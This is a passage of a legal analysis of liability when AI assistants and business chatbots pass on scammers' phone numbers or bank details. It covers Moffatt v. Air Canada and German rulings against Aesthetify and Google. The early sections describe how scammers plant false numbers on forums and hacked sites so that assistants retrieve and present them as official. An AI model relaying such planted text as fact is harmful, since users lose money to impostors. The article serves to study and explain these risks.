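# Who is liable when an AI assistant passes on a scammer's phone number or bank details

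## How false contact and payment details reach users through an assistant

An AI assistant is a system that answers questions or acts for a user, built on a language model (software that has learned to write from a very large body of text). Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT and the AI summaries above Google's search results. People ask these systems for practical facts such as an airline's phone number, a shop's web address or the bank account a supplier wants to be paid into. Scammers therefore leave false numbers, links and account details where assistants will read them. When an assistant repeats one, the user may ring an impostor or pay money into the wrong account.

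The user may bear that loss, or the law may shift it to the company that runs the assistant, the company that trained the model, the business whose name the scammer borrowed, or a bank. Few courts have ruled on payment details that a scammer planted for an assistant to find, so most of the law here comes by analogy from older disputes about search engines, careless advice, defective goods and fraudulent transfers. Which analogy fits depends largely on how the false detail got into the answer.

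### From the planted page to the payment

This kind of fraud predates AI assistants. Ovide (2024), in *Don’t trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam*, found what looked like impostors of Delta and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase in a prominent box in Google's ordinary search results. People who knew well how Google works told Ovide they had needed about 22 minutes to get a bogus business number into a similar spot.

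A scammer first publishes a phone number under a real company's name, for example on review sites or message boards. If the claim appears often enough, search systems may treat it as true. According to Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, some scammers also exploit the reputations of universities, charities, museums and government bodies by breaking into their websites and leaving files that the administrators do not notice.

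When a traveller asks for an airline's number, most assistants search the web, fetch some pages and give the text to the model to answer from, rather than relying on the model's memory alone. This step is called retrieval, and it can also draw on emails and files. If several pages put the same number next to the airline's name, that number is the model's most likely answer, unless the company running the assistant has added a check against a trusted list. Gizmodo notes that this does not corrupt the model itself. The assistant retrieves the planted text again for each answer.

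The assistant's part ends when the user dials the number. The person who picks up sounds like customer service and often knows the company's prices and procedures. Some impostors take card details over the phone, others email an authorisation form with an airline's logo, and others send a payment request for the caller to accept. Some call centres do the job the caller wanted but charge far more than the official fee, so it is less clear than in a plain theft how much the caller has lost and whether they will notice.

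A page of search links can also carry scam numbers, as Ovide's examples show, but it lists several sources with their web addresses. A user who sees one number on the airline's site and another on an unknown forum has a reason to hesitate. An assistant chooses among the sources before the user sees anything, then gives a single number in a fluent sentence. Users tend not to check further. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which users who saw a Google AI summary were about half as likely to click on a link, and a quarter ended their browsing session after the summary. Chirag Shah, who teaches at the University of Washington's Information School, told AARP that links beneath the answer can make things worse by lending it "a false sense of validity". This problem is worse with a planted number, because the link may lead to a real university's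 website where the number does appear.

An assistant that has fetched several pages could compare them itself. In December 2025, Gizmodo asked Perplexity, an AI search service, for the phone number of the airline Emirates. Perplexity declined to give one, citing conflicting numbers online, many of which belonged to third-party agencies. A user who receives a single answer relies on the assistant to make this comparison and cannot see whether it did. That makes it harder to blame users for failing to weigh sources they never saw, though a defendant will point out that they could still have gone to the airline's own website.

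### Documented incidents

The best-known victim is Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas. *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (The Washington Post, August 2025) reported that he searched Google for Royal Caribbean's customer service line to book a shuttle to a cruise ship. Rivlin said the number came from AI Overviews, the feature that writes a summary above Google's search results. The person who answered knew what the shuttles in Venice cost and where they stopped, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768. Two bogus charges appeared on his card the next day, and he cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

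The reporter found Google and ChatGPT giving the same number as a customer service line for other cruise companies, including Disney and Princess. Finding the same false number in two companies' systems, for several brands, is stronger evidence than one man's recollection of a search.

Google replied that AI Overviews and its search results effectively direct people to official customer service information for common searches. It said it had "taken action" on several of the numbers and was working on improvements for rarer queries. OpenAI said many of the pages behind the bogus number appeared to be gone, and that its answers can take time to update after a source removes abusive content. Rivlin mostly blamed the scammers and himself, while the reporter largely blamed Google, which had known about impostor numbers in its results for years. A court hearing a negligence claim would have to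 choose between similar positions.

A report from India in the same month has weaker evidence. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* repeats a Reddit user's account of a friend who searched for the customer care number of Swiggy, a delivery company, about a missing order from its Instamart grocery service. The person who answered asked the friend to share their screen and accept a payment request through UPI, India's instant payment system. Swiggy Instamart offers support only by chat, so any phone number would have been wrong. The account gives no figure for a loss.

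In December 2025 Aurascape, a company that sells security software for AI systems, described what its researchers believed to be the first real campaign to plant false airline phone numbers for AI assistants to find. When the researchers asked an assistant for the official Emirates reservations number, it gave them a scam call centre's number and labelled it the official hotline. A separate question about booking with British Airways produced the same number, described as "commonly used" by customers. Google's AI Overviews returned several more false Emirates numbers, with booking instructions. Even some correct answers drew on pages that also contained scam numbers. Aurascape has a commercial interest in reporting this kind of attack, but its central claim is modest and consistent with the Royal Caribbean episode.

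The problem continued after the companies promised improvements in 2025. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reported in September that three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, had used their detection system to find active campaigns against 374 well-known brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks. Thousands of new posts appeared each day, and assistants kept drawing on archived copies after websites had deleted the originals, so takedowns may not be enough to solve the problem.

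Security teams at most of the impersonated companies that the researchers contacted said that nobody had breached their systems, so the matter was not theirs to deal with. Google classed the report as "out of scope" for its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. This reads more like a decision about what Google will pay researchers for than a denial of liability, although Globes' headline treats it as a denial. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", since a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Gizmodo had the same difficulty when it tried to get a fake number in its own quick tests. A victim who sues will have it too, and without a screenshot may struggle to prove that the assistant ever gave the number.

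In October 2026 Couch-Friedman, who takes up travellers' complaints for the website The Points Guy, found that AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, still showed scam call centres as official lines. One traveller in the article, Marcia Hannon, had searched Google for Swiss International Air Lines because the number on her tickets did not work and the website's chat queue had not moved in an hour. She called the number Google displayed, which may have come from an AI summary or from an ordinary result. The impostor had her sign a card authorisation, and an unrelated online marketplace then charged her card $4,500. Hannon had approved the charge, but American Express had already flagged it as suspicious and did not approve it.

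Rivlin and Hannon both seem to have avoided the worst losses through their card companies, whose help depends on payment law and goodwill. Someone who has recovered the money has little left to sue for, which may partly explain why so few of these disputes reach a judge.

### How often assistants give wrong details

Data on how often assistants give wrong contact details is harder to find than reports of individual incidents. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* describes a test in which the firm asked seven AI systems 178 questions such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?" The systems supplied a number 91% of the time. Seer's staff compared those numbers with the brands' own customer service pages and found that 36% did not match.

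That 36% needs careful handling. Seer is a marketing agency that sells help with how brands appear in AI answers, so an alarming figure does it no harm. More importantly, a number that is missing from the customer service page need not belong to a criminal. It may be out of date, or it may be a genuine line for another department. Seer's own example is the hotel group IHG, for which different sources list different numbers that may all reach the company. The choice of yardstick matters a great deal as well: measured against the brands' Google Business Profiles, the match fell to 27%. (Seer also ranks the systems from 68% accurate for ChatGPT to 89% for Gemini. Those scores must come from some other measure, since an overall rate of 64% cannot lie below the worst of its parts.)

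In the same study, when an assistant cited a page for a number, the number appeared on that page 93% of the time, so the assistants were mostly copying numbers and seldom making them up. This is more useful for questions of liability than the study's more prominent figures. Of the sources the assistants cited, 59% belonged to third parties rather than the brand, including sites where the public can post.

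In a larger test from November 2026, the company Podqi looked at shops instead of phone numbers, asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy particular brands and which regional websites those brands had. The test covered about 151 brands (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*) and 6,795 answers (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that contained one, 57% recommended it as a place to buy, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper against it. Podqi counted sellers of knock-off goods as risky alongside sites that impersonate a retailer, so these percentages include more than outright theft.

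The two tests show that wrong details are common enough for a company running an assistant to foresee them, and an argument that the company was careless usually starts with foreseeability. Neither test measured how many people were scammed or how much money they lost.

### Planted and invented details

A scammer's number appears in an answer because somebody planted it in a source that the assistant read. Models also produce false details that appear in no source. In June 2025, people who searched Google for the non-emergency police line in Salem, Oregon, got the private number of the husband of Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute. He received voicemails about erratic drivers. Mitchell told AARP that the number was nowhere else on the internet, and concluded that Google's AI had made it up.

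Similar reports have followed, but the origin of the error is often less clear, and the three cases here may not have involved a fraudster. Gizmodo (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that a software developer in Israel began getting customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* describes a Spanish engineer who was contacted at least eight times in three months by people trying to reach pharmacies and other businesses. In both cases the model may have invented the link between the number and the business, or garbled a source. KTVQ's *Billings police* reports that a search for the non-emergency line in Billings, Montana, brought up several numbers in the AI Overview, all of them wrong.

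Whether a scammer planted a false detail or the model invented it matters legally because it determines who supplied the false statement. If the detail was planted, the company behind the assistant can argue that the information came from someone else, and that a criminal's deliberate act came between the assistant's answer and the loss. The first argument could decide a case in the United States, where online services have a strong defence for other people's information. If the model invented the detail, the company has no other author to blame. However, an invented phone number usually leads to a stranger or a dead line. That wastes time, and it may cause real harm if the caller needed the police, but it does not normally cost the caller $1,800. An invented detail leads to stolen money only if someone dishonest is at the other end, for instance because a scammer has registered a web address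 that a model tends to make up.

An assistant's answer can combine material from different sources. The digits in Aurascape's Emirates example came from a planted page, but it is hard to tell from outside whether the label "official" also came from that page, from the user's question, or from the model's own phrasing. The origin of that label might well matter to a court, since "official" is the word that persuades people to call.

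### The parties, and why the scammer is seldom one of them

Several companies may be involved between the planted page and the payment. The model developer trains and supplies the language model, and the deployer offers the assistant to users. Google and OpenAI do both for their own products, whereas a shop with a chatbot on its website is usually a deployer that rents its model from a developer. The impersonated business is the real airline or supplier whose name the scammer used. A bank, card company or payment service moves the money. The owner of the hacked or abused website is also involved, though unwittingly.

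The scammer is the person most clearly at fault and the least likely to pay. A lawsuit needs a named defendant, a court with power over that defendant, and assets to collect from. A phone number and a merchant name on a card statement don't reliably provide any of these. For *Deceptive by Design* (2026), the research organisation C4ADS worked with an Associated Press reporter, interviewed scammers based in Myanmar and the Philippines, and examined the software they used. One tool translated between more than 100 languages. Another handled conversations across 15 messaging platforms and let one scammer pass a victim on to the next. The report covers Southeast Asian scam compounds, not fake airline phone lines, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a call centre organised this way could take money from a traveller in Boston while everyone working there remained beyond the reach of American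 courts.

Victims therefore claim against whoever remains, and the type of claim depends on their relationship with that party. If a contract does not settle the matter, the claim will usually be in tort, the branch of law that lets people who have been wronged recover compensation from the party responsible. Most such claims allege negligence, so the claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, breached it and so caused the loss. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. A manufacturer, for example, may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product, however careful it was.

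Money lost without injury to a person or damage to property is pure economic loss, and courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for it when the cause is mere negligence. They worry, among other things, that a single careless statement could bring claims from an unlimited number of people. An assistant that gives the same wrong number to everyone who asks comes fairly close to that situation.

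### Three cases

Three invented cases, all of them pure economic loss, bring out the differences.

In the airline case, a traveller asks a general assistant for an airline's phone number. The assistant retrieves a number planted by a scammer and presents it as the airline's. The traveller calls and pays an impostor $1,800 to change a flight. The example closely follows the documented incidents, and the sum lies between Rivlin's $768 and Hannon's $4,500. The deployer has no connection with the airline, and the traveller may have paid nothing for the answer.

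**The retailer case.** A scammer posts a review on a shop's website that contains a false phone number for refunds. A customer asks the site's chatbot how to get a refund. The chatbot reads the shop's product pages, including the reviews, and repeats the false number, and the customer loses $1,800. The deployer and the impersonated business are the same company. It chose to offer customers the chatbot, the false number was on its website, and it has a contract with the person who lost the money.

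**The invoice case.** A firm uses an office assistant that can read its email. An employee asks which account to use for the next payment to a supplier. The assistant finds a forged message announcing the supplier's "new" bank details and reports them. The employee sends $48,000 to that account, and the real supplier remains unpaid. Forged notices fooled people long before assistants existed, but an employee who reads only a summary can't notice an odd sender's address or strange phrasing in the original message. Assistants can also make scam messages seem more credible. Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* describes an AI Overview that vouched for a scam email sent to the writer's partner. Consumer protection law may not help the firm in the invoice case, because it is a business.

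In a variant of the invoice case, the assistant is an agent, meaning it can operate other software for the firm, including its online banking. It reads the forged email, changes the supplier's account details and sends the $48,000 itself. Because no employee has read the false details, it is hard to apply any legal rule that asks whether a person relied on a false statement or whether the account holder approved the payment.

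## When a business's own chatbot gives the wrong details

In the retailer case, the customer can recover from the shop only if a court treats the chatbot's answer as the shop's own statement, which lawyers call attribution. This is rarely a problem when an employee gives the answer, because an employer is generally responsible for what its staff tell customers at work. A chatbot is neither an employee nor a person, and an airline in Canada and a beauty clinic in Germany both argued unsuccessfully that this freed them from liability.

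### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for bereavement. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the answer, which appears in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). According to the chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gave no reduction after the trip.

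Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for about C$1,640 and applied for the reduction six days after the death. Air Canada refused it. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not pay.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Taken literally, the argument would also free the airline from responsibility for its human staff. The more famous version, that the chatbot is a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, is tribunal member Christopher Rivers's summary of the argument's effect. Rivers called it "a remarkable submission". He said the chatbot was just a part of the website, and the airline was responsible for all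 the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

Besides attributing the chatbot's answer to Air Canada, Rivers had to find that the airline had been careless. Moffatt had not named a legal basis for the claim, and Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, a claim for loss caused by relying on a false statement made without reasonable care. He found carelessness quickly, although Air Canada had not told him what kind of chatbot it used or how anyone had tested it. His reasons mostly concern the customer. Moffatt had no way to know that the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, and customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. Those reasons are a good reply to the objection that Moffatt should have clicked the link, but they don't establish what the company should have done. In effect, Rivers treated the wrong answer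 as proof of carelessness, and the airline offered nothing to rebut it.

Rivers set out to put Moffatt in the position Moffatt would have been in without the false statement. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare with taxes, and the total came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. (Two of his additions are C$10 out, both to Moffatt's disadvantage, so the damages should have been C$670.88.)

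The decision has little formal weight. The tribunal is an online body that resolves certain claims of up to C$5,000, according to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* equates it with Ontario's Small Claims Court. Its decisions do not bind other courts, and a losing party can ask the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review them, as happened in *Air Passenger Rights v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2025). Rivers decided Moffatt's claim without an oral hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada.

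The airline also relied on its tariff (its standard contract terms) but never produced the relevant part. Rivers therefore did not have to decide whether a company can use its terms to exclude liability for a chatbot's mistakes, a question that could arise if another business does produce its contract.

### The invented specialist titles

The German judges heard a much fuller argument about attribution. Aesthetify GmbH sells minimally invasive beauty treatments. Its managing directors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, are doctors, but neither has completed the further training and examination required to become a specialist, or *Facharzt*, in Germany. In April 2025 the chatbot on the company's website answered yes when asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In reply to two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments",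 titles that do not exist. Each answer ended by offering an appointment.

The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent Aesthetify a warning letter. The company admitted the error and corrected the chatbot, but it would not sign a binding promise to stop, so the association sued in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, by calculating probabilities, and that no human decided any single answer. It said that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own web pages and FAQs. Both sides agreed that this material contained nothing false about the directors' qualifications. The chatbot had therefore generated the false details itself rather than repeating ones that someone had planted. Aesthetify had at some point advertised the genuine specialist titles of other doctors at the clinic, and the model may have moved a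 title from one doctor to another, but the court did not look into this.

The association relied on Germany's Unfair Competition Act, which prohibits misleading commercial practices, including false claims about a trader's qualifications. The court had to decide whether the chatbot's answers were Aesthetify's own "conduct". On 12 May 2026 it held that they were, because a company can also act through technical means (4 UKl 3/25). It drew on a 2021 decision in which the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had treated contracts assembled by software as the act of the company behind the software. The Hamm judges conceded that the older program used passages written by people, while a chatbot may compose its own. They did not think this mattered, because in both cases a company had decided to use the software, even if nobody could trace how it reached a particular answer.

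Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* reduces the test to two conditions. The company must be responsible for the tool and have enough influence over it. After the warning letter, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and a filter that suppressed the word *Facharzt*. The court treated these steps as evidence of influence. Nearly every business that runs a chatbot could do the same, so nearly all of them will meet this test.

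Aesthetify also argued that it had no duty to prevent the false answers because it could not have foreseen them. It relied on a milder rule in German law for those who give others the opportunity to break competition rules, such as operators of online marketplaces, who need take only possible and reasonable precautions. The court replied that this rule applies only when a third party commits the breach, and that a chatbot is not a third party. Aesthetify had broken the law itself, so it did not matter what it could have foreseen.

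The judges held that the company would have lost even under the milder rule. People choosing a cosmetic doctor obviously ask about specialist titles, and the law expects particular care from health businesses. Aesthetify or its contractor should have realised that the chatbot might make up an answer, and they could easily have prevented it, as the later repair showed. The court did not decide whether to treat users differently if they provoke a false answer with a loaded question.

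The court also did not accept that customers know chatbots make mistakes and will check their answers. The judges wrote that many people trust a machine more than a human, and that a company that thought otherwise would hardly have put a chatbot on its website. They cited no research on trust, but the Pew figures on how seldom people click past an AI summary are broadly consistent with their claim.

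The court issued an injunction barring Aesthetify from describing its directors as specialists. The company risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. It also had to pay the association €260 for the warning letter. No patient was a party to the case, and the court awarded no damages.

This makes the ruling less useful to someone who has lost money than it may seem. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) cites Hamm and *Moffatt* together as signs that courts are "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what their chatbots tell people on their own websites. That fairly describes how the Hamm court reached its main result. But an order to stop saying something costs a company far less than an order to compensate everyone who believed it, and Moffatt got compensation only because Rivers found the airline careless.

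Although the judgment comes from a Higher Regional Court, no lower court had examined the question, because German law sends this type of consumer-protection suit straight to that level. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) explains that the Hamm judges gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the questions of attribution were new. In June 2026, CMS listed the judgment as not final and DLA Piper described it as on appeal. There is no sign yet of a decision from the Federal Court of Justice. In late November, the German article *KI-Chatbots* (2026), which warns insurance brokers about the risk, still relied on the Hamm judgment.

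### Other countries

DLA Piper knew of no similar American ruling in June 2026, and none seems to have followed elsewhere. (German courts have continued to rule on AI answers, but the Aachen decision that Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, describes concerned Google's AI Mode and a hospital doctor, not a company's statements about itself.)

Small sums may be part of the reason. Bilanz's *Hilfe, falsche Info vom Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* (2026) describes a Swiss father who asked the chatbot of GoMo, a mobile phone company, about his daughter's data use in France. It told him her plan included up to three gigabytes. She used much less but got a bill for 44 francs. GoMo offered to cancel the bill only if she moved to a plan that cost five francs more. Its parent company paid up after a consumer programme on Swiss radio and television took an interest in the case. Hardly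 anyone would sue over 44 francs. Someone who lost $1,800 would be more likely to sue, though the claim would still be small.

A California law passed in 2025, AB 316, is consistent with the court rulings. It applies to civil cases against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, these defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", but they may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

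In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes legal opinions on new technology, issued a statement on AI harms in July 2026. The statement does not bind judges, and 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that few cases had reached the courts by then. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Taskforce thinks a business is more likely to be liable when it presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf, adopts the chatbot's output or publishes that output without adequate oversight. This test depends on how the business presents the chatbot to customers, whereas Hamm was based mainly on control and *Moffatt* on the chatbot being part of the website. All three should give the same result for an ordinary shop's chatbot.

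### A refund number that an outsider planted

In the retailer case, as in both rulings, the false answer concerns the business's own affairs. But the retailer's error came from a scammer, while the errors in the rulings came from the businesses' own systems. Aesthetify's model invented the titles. Air Canada never explained its chatbot's mistake, but nobody suggested that an outsider had caused it.

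The shop's lawyer would start with the Hamm court's remark about third parties, because the scammer is certainly a third party even though the chatbot is not. On this view, the shop is like the marketplace operator because someone else abused a service it offers to the public, and the shop owed only reasonable precautions.

That argument is strong for the review itself, because it appears under a stranger's name and few readers would take it for the shop's advice. Rivers wrote in *Moffatt* that Air Canada was responsible for *all* the information on its website. Taken literally, that would include customer reviews, but the case wasn't about anything customers had posted, so it would be rash to rely on his sentence for that point.

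The chatbot's answer is a different statement from the review. The customer asked the shop how to get a refund, and the shop's own tool replied on its behalf, without naming the stranger who wrote the review. If a sales assistant found a phone number on a note a customer had left on the counter and read it out to a caller as the refund line, the shop would have given out a wrong number, whoever wrote the note. The Hamm judgment supports this view, since the judges held the operator responsible for what its program worked out and presented as its own answer. The shop also had the influence that the court looked for, because it let the chatbot read the reviews and could have kept them out.

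The chatbot's statement is probably still attributed to the shop even if a scammer planted the number in a review. That might change if the chatbot had said that one reviewer gave the number, since the shop would then be reporting someone else's claim. It might also change if the scammer had broken into the shop's systems and rewritten the chatbot's instructions, because attribution rests on the shop's control, which it would have lost. The Hamm judges observed that the chatbot drew on material supplied to it, all of which, according to Aesthetify, was the company's own. Another court could treat a planted review differently on that basis, although the shop still chose to supply the reviews.

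The fact that a scammer planted the number matters far more to whether the shop was careless. A consumer association that followed the Hamm route would not need to show carelessness, so it might get an injunction even against a shop that had taken every sensible precaution. It would first have to persuade the court that a refund answer is a commercial practice, though the German definition does cover conduct after a sale. The injunction would not return the customer's $1,800. To recover that money, the customer would have to follow Moffatt and show carelessness, and the shop could offer more in its defence than Air Canada did. It could prove that it screened reviews for phone numbers and tested the chatbot with planted text, or that the scammer had disguised the number to get past the filter. The Taskforce would be receptive to such evidence. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability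 for AI harms* reports the Taskforce's view that a company is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse of an AI system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse.

In the retailer case, the shop should have prevented its chatbot from giving the wrong refund number. A shop can expect questions about refunds just as a cosmetic clinic can expect questions about specialist titles, and the shop knows its own refund number. It could have the chatbot take that number from a fixed record, or block every phone number that is not on a short approved list. The Hamm judges arguably assumed too quickly that an error that was easy to fix was also easy to prevent, since Aesthetify knew which word to block only after someone had complained. That objection has some force for false statements in general, because no company can list them all in advance.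 It is much weaker for phone numbers, because a shop has only a few genuine ones and newspapers have reported on planted numbers in AI answers since August 2025. A court might still ask less of a shop than of a medical business.

Most shops would buy the chatbot from a supplier and would want to blame that supplier for its mistakes. In Hamm, the Unfair Competition Act made Aesthetify responsible for its contractor's work as well as its own. In a negligence claim, choosing a reputable supplier might be some evidence of care, but it would not excuse a shop that fed the chatbot unscreened reviews. The shop may be able to recover its loss from the supplier under their contract. The model developer is harder to hold liable. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, the Taskforce concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not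 foresee.

A shop might also hope to protect itself with a notice beside the chat window, though neither court had to rule on one. A general warning that AI can make mistakes looks weak after Hamm, because the judges rejected the idea that customers treat every chatbot answer as something to check. A notice that the shop pays refunds only through the customer's account, and never asks for money by phone, would give the shop a better defence and might also stop the customer from paying a scammer.

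## When a search assistant repeats what it found: rulings outside the United States

Unlike a shop's chatbot, which speaks on the shop's behalf, a general assistant answers questions about companies it has no connection with. In the airline case, the deployer can argue that it only passed on a number someone else had published, and that the traveller knew this. Search engine operators have made this argument for years, often successfully. Since 2025, German courts have been deciding whether the argument still holds when a search engine writes an answer instead of listing links.

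### The older rules for search engines

Under German law, a person whose rights have been infringed can ask a court to order the *Störer*, or interferer, to stop, without having to show that the interferer was careless. A direct interferer causes the infringement itself, while an indirect interferer willingly contributes to someone else's. A search engine operator that only helps people find other people's pages is normally an indirect interferer, but it becomes a direct one if it adopts what those pages say as its own. Courts judge whether it has done so from the viewpoint of a sensible average user, and they are supposed to be cautious about finding that it has.

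The Federal Court of Justice applied these ideas to Google twice before AI summaries existed. The 2013 case concerned autocomplete, which had linked a businessman's name with "Scientology" and "fraud". The court held that Google was responsible for the suggestions in principle, because its own program had generated them from users' searches, but that it usually had to act only once it knew of a possible infringement. This summary of the reasoning comes from LG München I (2026), the Munich regional court's later ruling on AI Overviews.

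In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice gave search engine operators more protection for ordinary search results. It reasoned that nobody could make sense of the internet without search engines, and that a general duty to check pages could put their operators out of business. An operator also has no relationship with the people who write the pages, so it cannot easily investigate what they say. The operator therefore has to act only after it receives specific notice of an infringement that is obvious at first glance.

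This rule helps scam victims very little. If a traveller had found the planted number through an ordinary link, Google would not have been liable until somebody reported the number, and a report helps only people who search afterwards.

Australia's highest court reached a similar result by a different route in *Google v ACCC* (2013). The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the national consumer regulator, had complained about advertisements in Google's results that used the name of the advertiser's rival as their headline. For example, people who searched for the travel agency Harvey World Travel saw its name above a link to a competitor, STA Travel. Australian law prohibits misleading conduct in business even if the business took care. A lower appeal court had held that Google itself misled users because its system produced the advertisement in reply to their search.

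The High Court unanimously disagreed. The advertisers had chosen the words, Google's system had assembled them automatically, and ordinary users would have understood the message as the advertiser's. Google had neither adopted nor endorsed it. That reasoning would help an assistant that quoted a forum post and named the forum, but much less if the assistant wrote the sentence itself and gave the number as a fact.

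### The hosting exemption in EU law

The European Union has a notice rule in Article 6 of its Digital Services Act. A company that stores information at a user's request is not liable for it as long as the company does not know that the content is illegal. Once it finds out, it must act quickly to remove the content or block access to it. In a claim for damages, the company also loses its protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent.

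A forum where a scammer posts a fake phone number for an airline is a typical host, but an assistant that reads the forum does not fit the definition well. The scammer did not ask the assistant's deployer to store anything, and the assistant writes its answer for the person who asked the question.

The exemption also leaves courts free to order a host to end or prevent an infringement. In June 2026, the regional court in Cologne prohibited a Dublin-based search advertising service from showing certain advertisements that led to two sellers' pages (Landgericht Köln, 2026). A French pharmacy that makes medicines for cats requested the order. Advertisers wrote the advertisements, and the service largely did not check them before publication.

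### Munich: the summary is Google's own statement

The Munich case began when a German publishing house and one of its subsidiaries found that Google's search results described them as dishonest. When users typed the name of the group's online shop, Verlagshaus24, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026 the AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. According to the overview, the publishers lured customers into subscriptions and often changed their names. The overview also linked them to unrelated companies.

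The publishers sent Google a warning letter on 2 February, with a copy by email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

On 28 May the court granted most of the interim injunction the publishers sought (26 O 869/26), with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It held that Google was a direct interferer because the AI Overview was Google's own content. The Overview had summarised the search results in its own words and arranged them under its own headings. It gave a yes answer to the question, a list of the typical features of the supposed scam and advice on what to do. None of the linked pages presented the material that way. Google had to answer for the result because it had introduced the AI and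 only it could influence the algorithms.

The judges gave most weight to the claims that appeared in no source, which the AI had generated rather than copied from planted text. No linked page connected the publishers with the other companies. The first source the Overview cited was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it did not mention the publishers.

The judges also asked who else the publishers could have sued. The owners of the linked websites had never made the false statements, so if Google only had to remove obvious infringements, nobody would be liable for an invented accusation that took some investigation to disprove. The judges treated this gap as a further reason not to extend the 2013 and 2018 rules to AI Overviews.

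They did not think the practical reasons behind those rules applied either. Google can check an AI Overview against the pages it is based on without contacting anybody. And an AI Overview is a convenience, because people can already find their way around the internet with the links. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees this last point as the source of the judgment's force. It may also be the point that weakens most over time, because if people come to rely on assistants as they once relied on lists of links, a future court will find it harder to call the answers dispensable.

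At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker is responsible for a false statement even if the reader could disprove it with more research. Similarly, German courts already hold that a publisher can be liable for a newspaper headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects the impression, because many people read only the front page. The judges noted that the Overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. They added that the feature would be far less useful if everyone had to check every link. This point is difficult for Google to answer because the feature is meant to save people that work.

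The ruling does not establish that Google is liable for everything its AI gets wrong. The judges said Google might be required to check an answer only after someone had complained about it, but they did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. As PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out, the judges firmly rejected only the idea that Google need act solely on obvious infringements. A complaint requirement would be hard to reconcile with the finding that Google was a direct interferer, since a person who makes a statement does not normally get a warning before being held liable for it.

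A short passage in the ruling matters more for planted details than the court's better-known reasoning about invented ones. Google had submitted customer reviews and forum posts that complained about the publishers, so some of the Overview's claims may have had a basis in what other people had written. The court held that Google had adopted those claims anyway, because the Overview had made statements that did not appear in those words in the reviews. It also refused to accept reviews by unknown people as proof that the claims were true, and noted that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked them at all.

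Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal, but there is no sign yet of a decision. Under German procedure, interim injunction cases end at the higher regional court, so this one cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice unless someone also brings full proceedings. Vetrugno expects the Federal Court of Justice to take up the question in the appeal from Hamm, but that case concerns a clinic's chatbot describing the clinic's own doctors, so a ruling could leave open the question of liability for search assistants.

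### Berlin: a trade mark case

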